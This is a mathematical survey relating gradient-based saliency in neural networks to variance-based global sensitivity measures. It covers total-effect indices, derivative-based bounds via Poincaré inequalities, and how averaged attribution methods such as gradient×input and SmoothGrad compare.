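# Gradient-based saliency as an estimate of global sensitivity in neural networks

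## Saliency, total-effect indices and the mean squared gradient

Gradient-based saliency measures how strongly a neural network's output responds to each input variable at a particular point, using the partial derivative of the output with respect to that variable. Global sensitivity analysis, which statisticians and engineers developed for computer simulations, measures each variable's influence over the whole range of inputs. One of its standard measures, the total-effect index, is the share of the output's variance that involves a given variable when all the variables vary together. Total-effect indices often take much more computation than derivatives, so one alternative is to average derivatives over many points and use the result as a global measure. This works well in some cases but gives badly wrong results in others.

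### A network and its gradient

A trained network is a function f that maps a list of d numbers, x = (x_1, …, x_d), to an output. The inputs might be pixel intensities or a patient's laboratory results. If the network has several outputs, such as an image classifier's scores for each class, f is one of them.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the saliency map in its familiar form. It starts from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant, so the size of a pixel's weight measures how much the pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near a given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates its score by a linear function whose weights are the partial derivatives of the score at that image. One backward pass computes all of them. The map shows the absolute derivative at each pixel or, for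 colour images, the largest absolute derivative across the three channels. Below, "saliency" means the signed partial derivative ∂f/∂x_i at one point.

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) used gradients of class probabilities to explain single predictions. Their explanations were meant to capture peculiarities of one data point that a global summary would miss. Saliency's focus on one point is not a defect, but it becomes a problem when someone reads the result as a description of the whole model.

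### Flat regions

For a linear model, the gradient at one point also describes the effect of larger changes, since the slope is the same everywhere. For a network, the gradient can be zero at a point even though larger changes to the inputs affect the output. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives the example f(x) = ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 2), where the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a common network component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At (0, 0), the output is zero and stays zero under any small change to either input, so both derivatives are zero. Yet the output starts to rise once x_1 + x_2 exceeds 2.

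How much that matters depends on where the inputs usually fall. If x_1 and x_2 are independent standard normal variables, their sum exceeds 2 about 8 per cent of the time, and on those draws both derivatives equal 1. If both inputs stay within 0.5 of zero, the function is constant over that range and a saliency of zero is correct. The gradient at (0, 0) is the same in both cases, so a global statement about f also requires the input distribution, which is the probability distribution over which the inputs vary. For a network, this might be the distribution of its training data or a simpler distribution that an analyst uses in its place.

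This flatness also occurs in large trained networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, call it saturation. They tested for it in a 22-layer image classifier by multiplying every pixel of a photograph by a factor that rose from 0 to 1 and recording the winning class's score as the factor rose. For all thirty randomly chosen images, the score flattened before the photograph reached full brightness, and for most of them this happened when the factor was only 0.2. The final step that converts scores into probabilities was not the whole cause, because the scores before that step flattened too. In one photograph of a camera, the pixels with the largest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blanking those regions left the label unchanged and raised its score slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966.

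Their hypothesis is that a network's gradients for important features are large early in training and shrink once it has learned those features well, leaving typical inputs far from any decision boundary. That would make saturation a normal by-product of success. The experiment does have a limit for present purposes. A photograph at a fifth of its brightness is not a typical member of the training set, so the dimming curves show that the function is flat near real images without showing how often real images fall where it is steep. (Sundararajan and colleagues' own remedy, integrated gradients, averages along the dimming path, which is a different thing from averaging over an input distribution.)

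Sobol′ (2001) makes the same distinction in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*. Local sensitivity is the partial derivative at a point and describes one solution of a model, whereas global sensitivity describes the model over the whole region where its inputs can lie.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose now that the inputs are independent and that f(X) has a finite variance V. Begin with the mean of f and call it f_0. For each input i, hold X_i at a value x_i, average f over all the other inputs, and subtract f_0. What remains, f_i(x_i), is the effect of input i by itself. For each pair, average over everything outside the pair and subtract f_0 and the two single effects, which leaves the part f_ij that the two inputs produce only jointly. Continuing up to the full set of d inputs gives

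f(x) = f_0 + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j) + … + f_12…d(x_1, …, x_d).

Every term after the first averages to zero over any one of its own inputs, so different terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to V. Statisticians call this the ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition. Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, trace it to Hoeffding (1948) in statistics and Sobol′ (1969) in numerical integration. Each input can have any distribution, but the inputs must be independent, and the pixels of a photograph are not.

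The main-effect index of input i is the variance of f_i divided by V. The total-effect index is T_i/V, where T_i is the sum of the variances of all terms that involve input i, alone or with other inputs. The two indices can differ greatly. Sobol′ gives the example of a chemical model whose inputs are the amounts of two elements. Each element may have a small main effect while their joint term is large, because the compound that matters contains both.

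A two-input function shows all of this at once. Let

f(x) = x_1 + x_1·x_2,

with x_1 and x_2 independent standard normal variables. The mean f_0 is 0. Holding x_1 fixed and averaging over x_2 leaves x_1, so f_1 = x_1, with variance 1. Holding x_2 fixed and averaging over x_1 leaves nothing at all, so f_2 = 0. The joint term is f_12 = x_1·x_2, whose variance is also 1. Hence V = 2, and the main-effect indices are 1/2 and 0. The variances that involve x_1 are 1 and 1, so T_1 = 2 and its total-effect index is 1. For x_2 only the joint term counts, so T_2 = 1 and its index is 1/2.

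Total-effect indices usually add up to more than 1, since a joint term counts once for every input in it. Their sum, called the mean dimension, is the average number of inputs in a term, weighted by each term's share of the variance. Here it is 3/2, because half of the variance comes from a term with one input and half from a term with two. A function without interactions has mean dimension 1. Hoyt and Owen estimated the mean dimension for a network that classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels, and got values between 1.35 and 2.0 for the inputs to its final layer, so interactions among large groups of pixels can account for very little of the variance there.

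The total-effect indices always sum to at least 1. The two inputs in the ReLU example play identical roles, so if both are standard normal, each has a total-effect index of at least 1/2, even though its saliency at the origin is zero.

Saliency is also misleading for x_1 + x_1·x_2. The derivative is 1 + x_2 with respect to x_1 and x_1 with respect to x_2. At the average input, (0, 0), these are 1 and 0, so x_2 looks irrelevant even though half of the variance involves it. At (0, −1), both are zero. At (3, −1), they are 0 and 3, so x_2 is wrongly ranked above x_1.

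### Large moves and infinitesimal ones

The definition of T_i adds up a great many terms (2^(d−1) of them involve any given input), but there is a way round them that changes one input at a time. Draw a point X from the input distribution. Draw a fresh, independent value for input i, leave the other inputs as they are, and call the new point X′. Then

T_i = ½ · E[(f(X) − f(X′))²],

where E denotes the average over all such draws. The factor of one half comes from an elementary fact: two independent draws of the same quantity differ by a mean squared amount of twice its variance. With the other inputs held fixed, f(X) and f(X′) are two such draws, so the right-hand side is the variance that input i still causes once everything else is known, averaged over everything else. In the example, redrawing x_2 changes f by x_1·(x_2′ − x_2). The mean square of that is 1 × 2, and half of it is 1, which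 is T_2.

The formula is usually named after Jansen, who based an estimator on it in 1999; Sobol′ proves a version for groups of inputs. *The battle of total-order sensitivity estimators* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) compared eight estimators on randomly generated functions of 3 to 100 inputs, also varying the input distribution and the number of model runs. Jansen's was among the most accurate, both at ranking the inputs and at estimating the values of the indices. The formula does not require f to be differentiable. It also shows that, with independent inputs, T_i is zero only if the output does not depend on input i at all, as *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo, 2022) notes in applying these definitions to networks.

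Set beside it the mean squared gradient,

ν_i = E[(∂f/∂x_i)²],

which is the squared saliency averaged over the input distribution. Both quantities average a squared response to a change in one input. They differ in the size of the change: in T_i the input jumps to another value from its whole range, and in ν_i it moves by an infinitesimal amount.

This difference hardly matters when f is linear in x_i, with a slope that may depend on the other inputs. The change in f is then the slope times the distance moved, and the mean squared distance is twice the input's variance σ_i², so T_i = σ_i²·ν_i exactly. The example function is linear in each input, and its mean squared gradients, E[(1 + x_2)²] = 2 and E[x_1²] = 1, equal T_1 and T_2.

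The agreement fails when the model curves along an input. Suppose a third standard normal input enters the model through a separate term, x_3 + 0.1·sin(50·x_3). The sine part changes the output by at most 0.1 and raises T_3 only from 1 to 1.005. But the slope of the term is 1 + 5·cos(50·x_3), which varies between −4 and 6, so ν_3 is 13.5. Using ν_3 as an estimate of T_3 would overstate the input's importance more than thirteenfold. For smooth functions of independent normal inputs, σ_i²·ν_i can overstate T_i but never understate it. How much fine oscillation a trained network contains is an empirical question.

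Unlike T_i, ν_i also depends on the units of the input. If the input is a mass, recording it in grams instead of kilograms divides ν_i by a million. Comparing inputs by their raw mean squared gradients therefore makes sense only if the inputs share a scale.

### From elementary effects to the mean squared gradient

The mean squared gradient came out of attempts to make sensitivity analysis practical for slow simulators. In *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, Morris (1991) wanted to find the important inputs of a complicated deterministic program without assuming that only a few inputs matter or that the output changes monotonically with each. His method starts at a random point on a grid of input values, moves one input by a fixed step Δ, and records the change in output divided by Δ, which Morris called an elementary effect. It then moves the next input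 from the new point, and continues until every input has moved once. The whole process is repeated from other random grid points, typically between 10 and 50 times. The mean of an input's elementary effects indicates its overall influence, and a large standard deviation indicates that its effect is nonlinear or depends on other inputs.

The mean can hide an input's influence because positive and negative effects cancel. In the example function, the elementary effect of x_2 equals x_1 for any step size, so it averages to zero. Morris's standard deviation would reveal this, but an analyst has to look at both numbers for every input. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, thought that impractical for models with many inputs and outputs. They averaged the absolute values of the effects instead and called the result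 μ*. With infinitesimal steps, μ* would be about 1.17 for x_1 and 0.80 for x_2. They also considered squares but rejected them because the mean absolute deviation is statistically more robust. In their tests, μ* ranked inputs much as total-effect indices do, though they had no proof of a link.

In *Monte Carlo evaluation of derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, Kucherenko, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues (2009) replaced the finite step with the derivative, averaged it over points from the whole input space, and found a link with total-effect indices in numerical comparisons. They also introduced the name still used in the sensitivity literature, derivative-based global sensitivity measures (DGSM). Sobol′ and Gershman had earlier proposed a normalised integral of derivatives. In *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, Sobol′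 and Kucherenko (2009) then proved an inequality between ν_i and T_i for uniform and for normal inputs. They considered absolute and squared derivatives equivalent in practice, and the inequality the only real argument for using the squares.

With Morris's grid at four levels, the step that Campolongo and colleagues describe as convenient is two thirds of an input's range. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, count such long steps as a drawback because the steps cannot properly register much shorter features of the function, and they call the derivative version much more accurate. That is true for measuring slope, but redrawing an input also compares points that are far apart. In the ripple example, a long step would have given a better estimate of T_3 than the exact derivative does. The move to derivatives brought a theorem and a cleaner numerical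 method, but it also took the measure further from the quantity it was supposed to approximate.

### Screening and ranking

Analysts use sensitivity measures mainly for screening and ranking, which require different degrees of accuracy. Screening means finding inputs that matter so little that they can be fixed at some value, and ranking means putting the influential inputs in order.

Total-effect indices suit screening because they show how much error freezing an input introduces. If T_i/V is 0.01 and an analyst freezes input i at a value drawn at random from its distribution, the redraw formula implies that the mean squared error of the simplified model will average 2 per cent of V. Sobol′ proves that no choice of value brings the error below 1 per cent, and that a random choice keeps it under 3 per cent at least half the time. A small main-effect index does not guarantee a small error.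 In x_1 + x_1·x_2, the second input has a main effect of zero, but freezing it produces an error of at least half the variance.

Screening is the easier use of the mean squared gradient ν_i. *Gradient-enhanced global sensitivity analysis with Poincaré chaos expansions* (2025) restates mild conditions under which the model does not depend on input i if ν_i is exactly zero. If ν_i is merely small, the 2009 inequality guarantees that T_i is also small. An inflated ν_i, like that of the rippled input, does limited harm in screening because it only leads the analyst to keep an input that could have been dropped.

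Ranking has no such margin for error. Sobol’ and Kucherenko built a function of four inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, as a warning:

f(x) = Σ (x_i − ½) + 50·(x_1 − ½)·(x_2 − ½)⁵.

The total-effect indices are 0.289 for each of the first two inputs and 0.237 for each of the others, so all four matter about equally. The mean squared gradients are 1.22, 3.26, 1 and 1. By that measure x_2 outweighs the other three together, because the fifth power is nearly flat in the middle of the range and steep at its ends. Screening by mean squared gradient would not wrongly drop any input, but ranking by it would single out x_2, even though x_2 matters about as much as the others.

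A trained network can have flat regions, ripples and kinks all at once, and its inputs are seldom independent or normally distributed. The question is when averages of its gradients can still replace total-effect indices for deciding which inputs to discard, and what further conditions are needed for them to rank the remaining inputs correctly.

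## Bounds for uniform and normal inputs

The short proof of the inequality that Sobol′ and Kucherenko published in 2009 shows why the mean squared gradient can be far too large for an input that hardly matters. Here the inputs are independent, and g_i is ∂f/∂x_i, the saliency of input i at a point.

### The gradient upper bound

The first step is to isolate the part of f that involves input i. Fix all the other inputs at some values z, average f over x_i, and subtract that average from f:

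u_i(x_i, z) = f(x_i, z) − E[f(X_i, z)].

For every z, u_i averages to zero over x_i. The subtracted average does not depend on x_i, so u_i and f have the same derivative with respect to x_i, g_i. Averaging f over x_i removes exactly the ANOVA terms that involve input i, so u_i is the sum of those terms and T_i = E[u_i²].

With z fixed, u_i is a function of one variable, and the Poincaré inequality applies to it. This inequality limits how much a function can vary if its slope is small almost everywhere: for many distributions of X_i there is a number C such that

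Var h(X_i) ≤ C · E[h′(X_i)²]

for every sufficiently smooth function h. The smallest such number is the Poincaré constant, C_i. Since u_i has mean zero in x_i, its variance for fixed z is just its mean square, and therefore the average of u_i² over x_i is at most C_i times the average of g_i² over x_i. This holds for each z separately. Averaging both sides over z gives

T_i ≤ C_i·ν_i, and so T_i/V ≤ C_i·ν_i/V.

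The right-hand side of the second inequality is the gradient upper bound. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2018) give essentially this argument in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*. The last step relies on independence, because X_i must have the same distribution, and so the same constant, whatever the values of the other inputs. It must also be possible to recover f by integrating its derivative along x_i, so f can have kinks but not jumps.

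The proof uses neither the number of inputs nor the strength of their interactions, so any looseness in the bound comes only from the shape of f along x_i.

The Poincaré constant is 1/π², or about 0.101, for an input that is uniform on [0, 1], and (b − a)²/π² for one that is uniform on [a, b]. For a normal input it is the variance σ_i², whatever the mean. No distribution can have a Poincaré constant below its variance, since the inequality must hold for h(x) = x, whose slope is 1. The normal distribution attains this minimum, and the constant for the uniform distribution on [0, 1] is fairly close to its variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. Some distributions have no Poincaré constant.

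### Where the looseness comes from

The constant for the uniform distribution follows from a Fourier expansion, which also shows how much the bound overstates T_i for any given function. On [0, 1], any function with finite variance is a constant plus a sum of cosines:

h(x) = c_0 + Σ c_k·√2·cos(kπx), with k = 1, 2, 3, …

The factor √2 gives each cosine a variance of 1, and different cosines are uncorrelated, so the variance of h is Σ c_k². Differentiation turns the k-th cosine into −kπ·√2·sin(kπx). The average product of two different sines is zero and the mean square of each √2·sin(kπx) is 1, so the mean squared slope of h is Σ k²π²c_k². (This requires nothing special of h at 0 and 1, because the sines vanish there and integration by parts leaves no boundary terms.)

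Each factor k²π² is at least π², so the variance of h is at most 1/π² times its mean squared slope. This proves the Poincaré inequality for uniform inputs. The constant 1/π² is the smallest possible, because cos(πx) has variance 1/2 and mean squared slope π²/2, which makes the two sides equal.

For a function of many inputs, the coefficients of the expansion along x_i depend on the other inputs, but the bookkeeping is the same. Let T_{i,k} be the part of T_i that comes from the k-th cosine in x_i. Then

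T_i = Σ T_{i,k} and ν_i/π² = Σ k²·T_{i,k}.

The ratio of the gradient upper bound to the true index is therefore the average of k², weighted by each cosine's share of T_i. For cos(10πx), which makes five full waves between 0 and 1, the bound is 100 times too large. *Global sensitivity analysis using derivative-based sparse Poincaré chaos expansions* (Lüthen, Roustant and colleagues, 2021) proves the general version, in which each suitable distribution has its own basis functions and weights, and the weights increase without limit.

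The overestimate is milder when f is linear in x_i. If the slope is a, then T_i = a²/12 and ν_i = a², so the bound is 12/π², or about 1.22, times T_i. The first cosine accounts for 98.6 per cent of the line's variance. The rest is in the third, fifth and higher odd cosines, whose weights of 9, 25 and so on produce the whole excess. These higher frequencies appear because every cosine in the expansion has zero slope at 0 and 1, while the line has slope a throughout.

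For normal inputs, Hermite polynomials take the place of the cosines. In terms of the standardised input t = (x_i − μ_i)/σ_i, where μ_i is the mean, they begin

1, t, (t² − 1)/√2, (t³ − 3t)/√6, …

Each one after the first has mean 0 and variance 1, and they are uncorrelated with one another. Differentiating the polynomial of degree k gives √k times the polynomial of degree k − 1. If T_{i,k} is now the part of T_i with degree k in x_i, it follows that

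σ_i²·ν_i = Σ k·T_{i,k}.

The smallest weight is 1, which proves the upper bound with the constant σ_i². Functions that are linear in x_i attain equality, so the constant cannot be smaller.

A rapid oscillation has most of its variance in very high degrees, so its mean squared slope can far exceed its variance even with a weight of k rather than k². The ripple 0.1·sin(50·x_3) from the earlier example has a variance of 0.005 and a mean squared slope of 12.5. Its average degree is the ratio of the two, 2,500, which is the square of its frequency.

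Nothing limits the looseness. The function cos(kπx) has a variance of 1/2 for every k, while its mean squared slope grows as k². So there is no positive constant c for which T_i ≥ c·ν_i holds for all functions, and high-degree Hermite polynomials rule out such a constant for normal inputs too. This is what makes ranking by ν_i unsafe. Take two uniform inputs and

f(x) = 5·cos(πx_1) + cos(10πx_2).

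Here T_1 = 12.5 and T_2 = 0.5, so the first input matters 25 times as much as the second. But ν_1/π² is 12.5 and ν_2/π² is 50, so the second input ranks first by a factor of four when the inputs are ordered by these bounds. The gradient upper bound on the second input's total-effect index is 3.8, which is uninformative because the index never exceeds 1.

### Weighting the squared gradient

The 22 per cent excess for straight lines on [0, 1] is avoidable. It disappears if the average of g_i² gives less weight to slopes near the ends of the interval. The reason is visible in the redraw formula, which makes T_i half the mean squared change in f from a redraw of input i. The difference between f at x_i and at the new value x_i′ is the integral of g_i between those two values. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its square is at most the distance between them times the integral of g_i² over the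 same stretch. A slope at the point t contributes only when the two values fall on opposite sides of t, which seldom happens if t is near 0 or 1. Averaging over all pairs of values gives it a weight of t(1 − t)/2, and so

T_i ≤ ½·E[X_i(1 − X_i)·g_i²].

Equality holds when g_i does not change along x_i, that is, when f is linear in x_i. Kucherenko and Song (2016) proposed this weighted measure in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, using a classical inequality for functions of one variable. Their linear example attains equality, although they write that only constant functions do.

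The weight tightens the bound when the function is steepest near the ends of the range. In Sobol′ and Kucherenko's warning example, which contains a fifth power, the unweighted bound for x_2 is 3.2 times the true value and the weighted bound is 1.3 times. The weight helps little when the function oscillates. For cos(10πx), it reduces the bound only from 100 to about 82 times the true value. For cos(πx), which is steepest in the middle of the range, the unweighted bound is exact and the weighted bound is 7 per cent too high. Both bounds are valid and use the same gradients, so an analyst can compute both and keep the smaller.

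On an interval from a to b, the weight becomes (x_i − a)(b − x_i)/2. The table of weights in Kucherenko's lecture slides, *The history of Derivative based Global Sensitivity Analysis*, also divides this by b − a, which is correct only when b − a = 1.

A weighted average can be exact for linear functions without being an upper bound. Sobol′ and Kucherenko had earlier proposed the weight (1 − 3x_i + 3x_i²)/6, which comes from replacing the difference in the redraw formula with the slope at the starting point times the distance moved. This weight gives the exact T_i when f is linear in x_i. But the weight is largest at the ends of the interval, and for cos(πx) it yields 0.29 when T_i is 0.5. The inequality that Kucherenko and Iooss quote for this weight includes an extra factor of 24/π², about 2.4.

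Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On one dimensional weighted Poincaré inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, instead start from a monotonic function chosen by the analyst and build the weight for which that function attains equality. The bound is then tight if the input's main effect resembles the chosen function, and they show how to estimate a suitable function from data. For a normal input, choosing a linear function gives the constant weight σ_i², so the weighted bound is the same as the ordinary gradient upper bound. Heredia (2026), in *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions*, extends weighted bounds to blocks of inputs, with dependence within each block.

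### Lower bounds on the unit interval

Since ν_i alone gives no lower bound, some other information about f has to come in. The simplest is a limit on the slope at every point. If |g_i| lies between L and U everywhere, then by the mean value theorem a redraw of input i changes f by at least L and at most U times the distance moved. Half the mean squared distance is the input's variance, here 1/12, so

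L²/12 ≤ T_i ≤ U²/12.

For any other distribution with a finite variance, σ_i² replaces 1/12. If both inputs in the earlier example, x_1 + x_1·x_2, are uniform on [0, 1], the slope along x_1 is 1 + x_2, which ranges from 1 to 2. T_1 therefore lies between 0.083 and 0.333, and its true value is 0.194. The bounds are usually much less informative for a network, because a single flat region makes L zero and a single steep region determines U, even if inputs rarely fall there.

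The other lower bounds rest on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any function φ of the inputs,

(E[φ·u_i])² ≤ E[φ²]·T_i.

This gives a lower bound on T_i whenever an analyst can compute the left-hand side. Kucherenko and Song use two choices of φ to derive the bounds they call LB1 and LB2.

For LB1, φ is the gradient g_i itself. The product u_i·g_i is half the derivative of u_i², so its integral from 0 to 1 depends only on the values of u_i at the two ends:

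T_i ≥ (E[u_i(1, Z)² − u_i(0, Z)²])² / (4ν_i),

where Z stands for the other inputs. To compute it without knowing u_i, one replaces the difference of squares by [f(1, Z) − f(0, Z)]·[f(1, Z) + f(0, Z) − 2f(X)], which has the same average. LB1 works best for functions that climb steeply towards one end: for exp(10x) it recovers 80 per cent of the variance. For a straight line it is zero, because u_i is equally far from zero at both ends. Ripples also weaken it, since ν_i stands in the denominator.

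LB2 uses a power of the input, φ = x_i^m with m > 0. Integration by parts turns E[X_i^m·u_i] into an expression with one boundary value and one weighted average of the gradient, and the result is

T_i ≥ (2m + 1)/(m + 1)² · (E[f(1, Z) − f(X)] − E[X_i^(m+1)·g_i])².

The analyst can choose m. For a function with constant slope a, the expression in the large brackets is a·m/(2(m + 2)). The bound is largest when m is about 3.7, where it is 0.48 times the true value. This ratio is lower if the slope varies with the other inputs, because LB2 then contains the square of the average slope, while T_i contains the average of the squared slope. If positive and negative slopes cancel, LB2 is zero.

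Subtracting a constant from φ removes more than half of the shortfall for a straight line. Since u_i averages to zero over x_i, the subtraction leaves E[φ·u_i] unchanged but can make E[φ²] smaller. The best constant to subtract from x_i^m is its mean. Roustant, Gamboa and Iooss (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis and Generalized Chaos Expansions. Lower Bounds for Sobol indices*, subtract this mean and obtain the same formula with m² in place of (m + 1)² in the denominator. With m = 1, the bound is four times as large as before and exact for a straight line with constant slope.

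They also use the first cosine as φ, which gives

T_i ≥ (2/π²)·(E[sin(πX_i)·g_i])².

The cosine bound is more practical to compute because it needs only the gradients. LB1 and LB2 need values of f with each input moved to the end of its range, so they take more function evaluations as the number of inputs, d, grows. If reverse-mode differentiation supplies the gradients, Kucherenko and Song put the total for LB1 and LB2 at 2d + 6 function evaluations per sampled point, compared with at most 6 for the upper bounds. For a network with 784 input pixels, that is 1,574 evaluations compared with at most 6.

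The table below gives each bound as a multiple of the true T_i for four functions of one uniform input.

| Bound | x | x² | cos(πx) | cos(10πx) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient upper bound | 1.22 | 1.52 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Weighted upper bound | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.07 | 82 |
| LB1 | 0 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| LB2, best m | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Centred LB2, m = 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0 |
| First-cosine lower bound | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0 |

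The better upper and lower bounds confine T_i to a narrow range for the three gently varying functions, but they barely constrain it for the oscillating one.

With several inputs, a lower bound whose φ depends on x_i alone, such as LB2 or the cosine bound, can never exceed the main-effect variance, because E[φ·u_i] then involves only the main effect f_i. An input that acts only through interactions therefore gets a lower bound of zero. The 2019 paper addresses this by adding terms in which φ is the product of a function of x_i and a function of x_j. For x_1 + x_1·x_2 with both inputs uniform between −½ and ½, the first cosine alone gives a lower bound of 0.0821 on T_1. Adding the product term raises the bound to 0.0889, and the true value is 0.0903.

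### A two-sided bound for normal inputs

For normal inputs the lower bound becomes very simple. Take φ = x_i − μ_i. Integration by parts against the normal density gives

E[(X_i − μ_i)·u_i] = σ_i²·E[g_i],

and E[φ²] is σ_i². Cauchy–Schwarz then yields σ_i⁴·(E[g_i])² ≤ σ_i²·T_i. Dividing by σ_i² and adding the upper bound from before,

σ_i²·(E[g_i])² ≤ T_i ≤ σ_i²·E[g_i²].

The lower bound uses the square of the average gradient, and the upper bound uses the average of the squared gradient. One batch of gradients is enough to estimate both, and they differ by σ_i² times the variance of the gradient.

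The survey by Kucherenko and Iooss has a weaker lower bound, with σ_i⁴/(μ_i² + σ_i²) in place of σ_i², because its proof applies Cauchy–Schwarz to x_i rather than to x_i − μ_i. Kucherenko and Song had stated the stronger bound, but their proof works only for a mean of zero. The gap between the two bounds depends on where the input's scale has its zero. For a temperature with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C, the weaker bound is 17 times smaller than the stronger one. With the same temperature in kelvin, it is more than 3,400 times smaller, although T_i has not changed.

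The reason the gradient varies affects how informative the two-sided bound is. In x_1 + x_1·x_2 with standard normal inputs, the mean gradient along x_1 is 1, and the bound places T_1 between 1 and 2. The true value is 2, the top of the interval. The rippled term in x_3 also has a mean slope of 1, but the bound places T_3 between 1 and 13.5, and the true value is 1.005, almost at the bottom.

In the Hermite expansion, the upper bound exceeds T_i by Σ (k − 1)·T_{i,k}, which comes entirely from nonlinearity along x_i. T_i exceeds the lower bound by everything except the linear part of the main effect, so this gap includes all interactions involving x_i. We cannot tell from a large gradient variance alone which gap is large.

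Second derivatives can help. Roustant, Gamboa and Iooss raise the lower bound by adding, for every other input j, the term

σ_i²·σ_j²·(E[∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j])².

For x_1 + x_1·x_2, the cross-derivative is 1 everywhere, so the lower bound rises from 1 to 2 for x_1 and from 0 to 1 for x_2. Both lower bounds now equal the upper bounds, so T_1 = 2 and T_2 = 1, and there is no need to estimate the variance.

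The two-sided bound also gives a sufficient condition for ranking two inputs. If σ_i²·(E[g_i])² is greater than σ_j²·E[g_j²], then T_i is greater than T_j, because the lower bound on T_i exceeds the upper bound on T_j. The condition fails for many pairs that the mean squared gradient ranks correctly, but where it holds, the ranking does not depend on the model being close to linear.

### Interactions between two inputs

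Mean squared cross-derivatives give an upper bound on interactions in the same way that ν_i gives one on total effects. Define

ν_ij = E[(∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j)²],

and let T_ij be the sum of the variances of all ANOVA terms that involve both input i and input j. These terms average to zero over x_i and also over x_j. Applying the Poincaré inequality along x_i and then along x_j gives

T_ij ≤ C_i·C_j·ν_ij.

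Kucherenko and Iooss describe using this bound to find pairs of inputs that do not interact. For x_1 + x_1·x_2 with standard normal inputs, the bound is 1, which is the exact variance of the joint term. With inputs uniform on [0, 1], the bound is 1.48 times that variance, because the factor of 1.22 for a straight line is applied once for each input.

The second application of the inequality requires g_i to be smooth along x_j, but a ReLU network's gradient is constant within each linear region and jumps at the boundaries. Its second derivatives are therefore zero wherever they exist, so ν_ij computed from them is zero no matter how strongly x_i and x_j interact.

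## What each saliency or attribution method estimates when averaged

The bounds so far concern the raw gradient, but people who explain networks often multiply the gradient by the input, average it over noisy copies of the input or integrate it along a path. An attribution method is any rule that gives each input a score for one prediction or a share of that prediction. Such methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5. The methods' averages over the input distribution also differ, and only some have a proved connection with T_i. In this section, the inputs are independent and, unless stated otherwise, standard normal.

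### Signed, absolute and squared gradients

For a normal input, the mean signed gradient E[g_i] gives the earlier lower bound on T_i, σ_i²·(E[g_i])². This bound relies on the normal density falling to zero at both ends. If an input is uniform on [0, 1], its mean gradient is the average difference between f at 1 and f at 0, which can be large even when f has very little variance. For example, the function x^100 has a mean gradient of 1 and a variance of 0.005.

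The mean absolute gradient E|g_i| is the limit of Campolongo and colleagues' μ* for infinitesimal steps. Kucherenko and Iooss link it to the mean squared gradient ν_i by the inequalities

(E|g_i|)² ≤ ν_i ≤ L·E|g_i|

if the absolute slope never exceeds L. Combined with the gradient upper bound, the second inequality gives T_i ≤ C_i·L·E|g_i|. The trouble is L, which can be enormous for a network. Suppose that f is linear in x_i and that its slope, set by the other inputs, is 100 on one draw in a hundred and zero otherwise. The mean absolute gradient is 1, the same as for the function x_i, but T_i is 100 times as large. The mean squared gradient gets both cases exactly right. An absolute average can therefore badly underrate an input that matters rarely but strongly.

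Without a limit on the slope, E|g_i| gives neither an upper nor a lower bound.

### Gradient × input

Gradient × input multiplies each partial derivative by the value of its input, giving x_i·g_i(x). Unlike ν_i, this product doesn't change when the input is rescaled, because it has the same units as the output. But it does depend on where the input's scale places zero. If a model is linear in the temperature from the earlier example, the mean square of gradient × input is 17 times T_i when the temperature is measured in Celsius and more than 3,400 times T_i when it is measured in kelvin.

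Centring the input removes this problem but leaves another. The mean square is

E[X_i²·g_i²],

which gives almost no weight to slopes near x_i = 0. If f rises steeply from −1 to 1 between x_i = −0.1 and x_i = 0.1 and is flat elsewhere, T_i is about 0.95, while the mean square of gradient × input is about 0.03. Making the rise steeper brings the second number as close to zero as one likes, so no constant can turn it into an upper bound. This matters for a classifier whose decision boundary runs through the middle of the data.

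For a standard normal input, integration by parts shows that the signed average E[X_i·g_i] equals E[(X_i² − 1)·f], which measures the quadratic part of the input's main effect. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, half the square of this average is a lower bound on T_i. The bound is exact when f = x_i² but zero when f = x_i, even though people often justify the score by appeal to linear models.

### SmoothGrad and VarGrad

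Raw saliency maps of images tend to look grainy. Smilkov and colleagues, in *SmoothGrad* (2017), add noise to many copies of an image and average their saliency maps. With signed gradients and normal noise ε of standard deviation s in every input, the result is

SG_i(x) = E[g_i(x + ε)].

Since differentiation and averaging can trade places under mild conditions, this is exactly the gradient of a smoothed model,

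f_s(x) = E[f(x + ε)].

Sarpong and Commey's formula for SmoothGrad averages absolute gradients instead of signed ones, and they point out that the result is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model.

Smoothing weakens rapid variation much more than slow variation. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, show that averaging signed gradients over noise multiplies each frequency in the function by the Fourier transform of the noise distribution. For normal noise and a wave sin(kx), the factor is

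exp(−k²s²/2).

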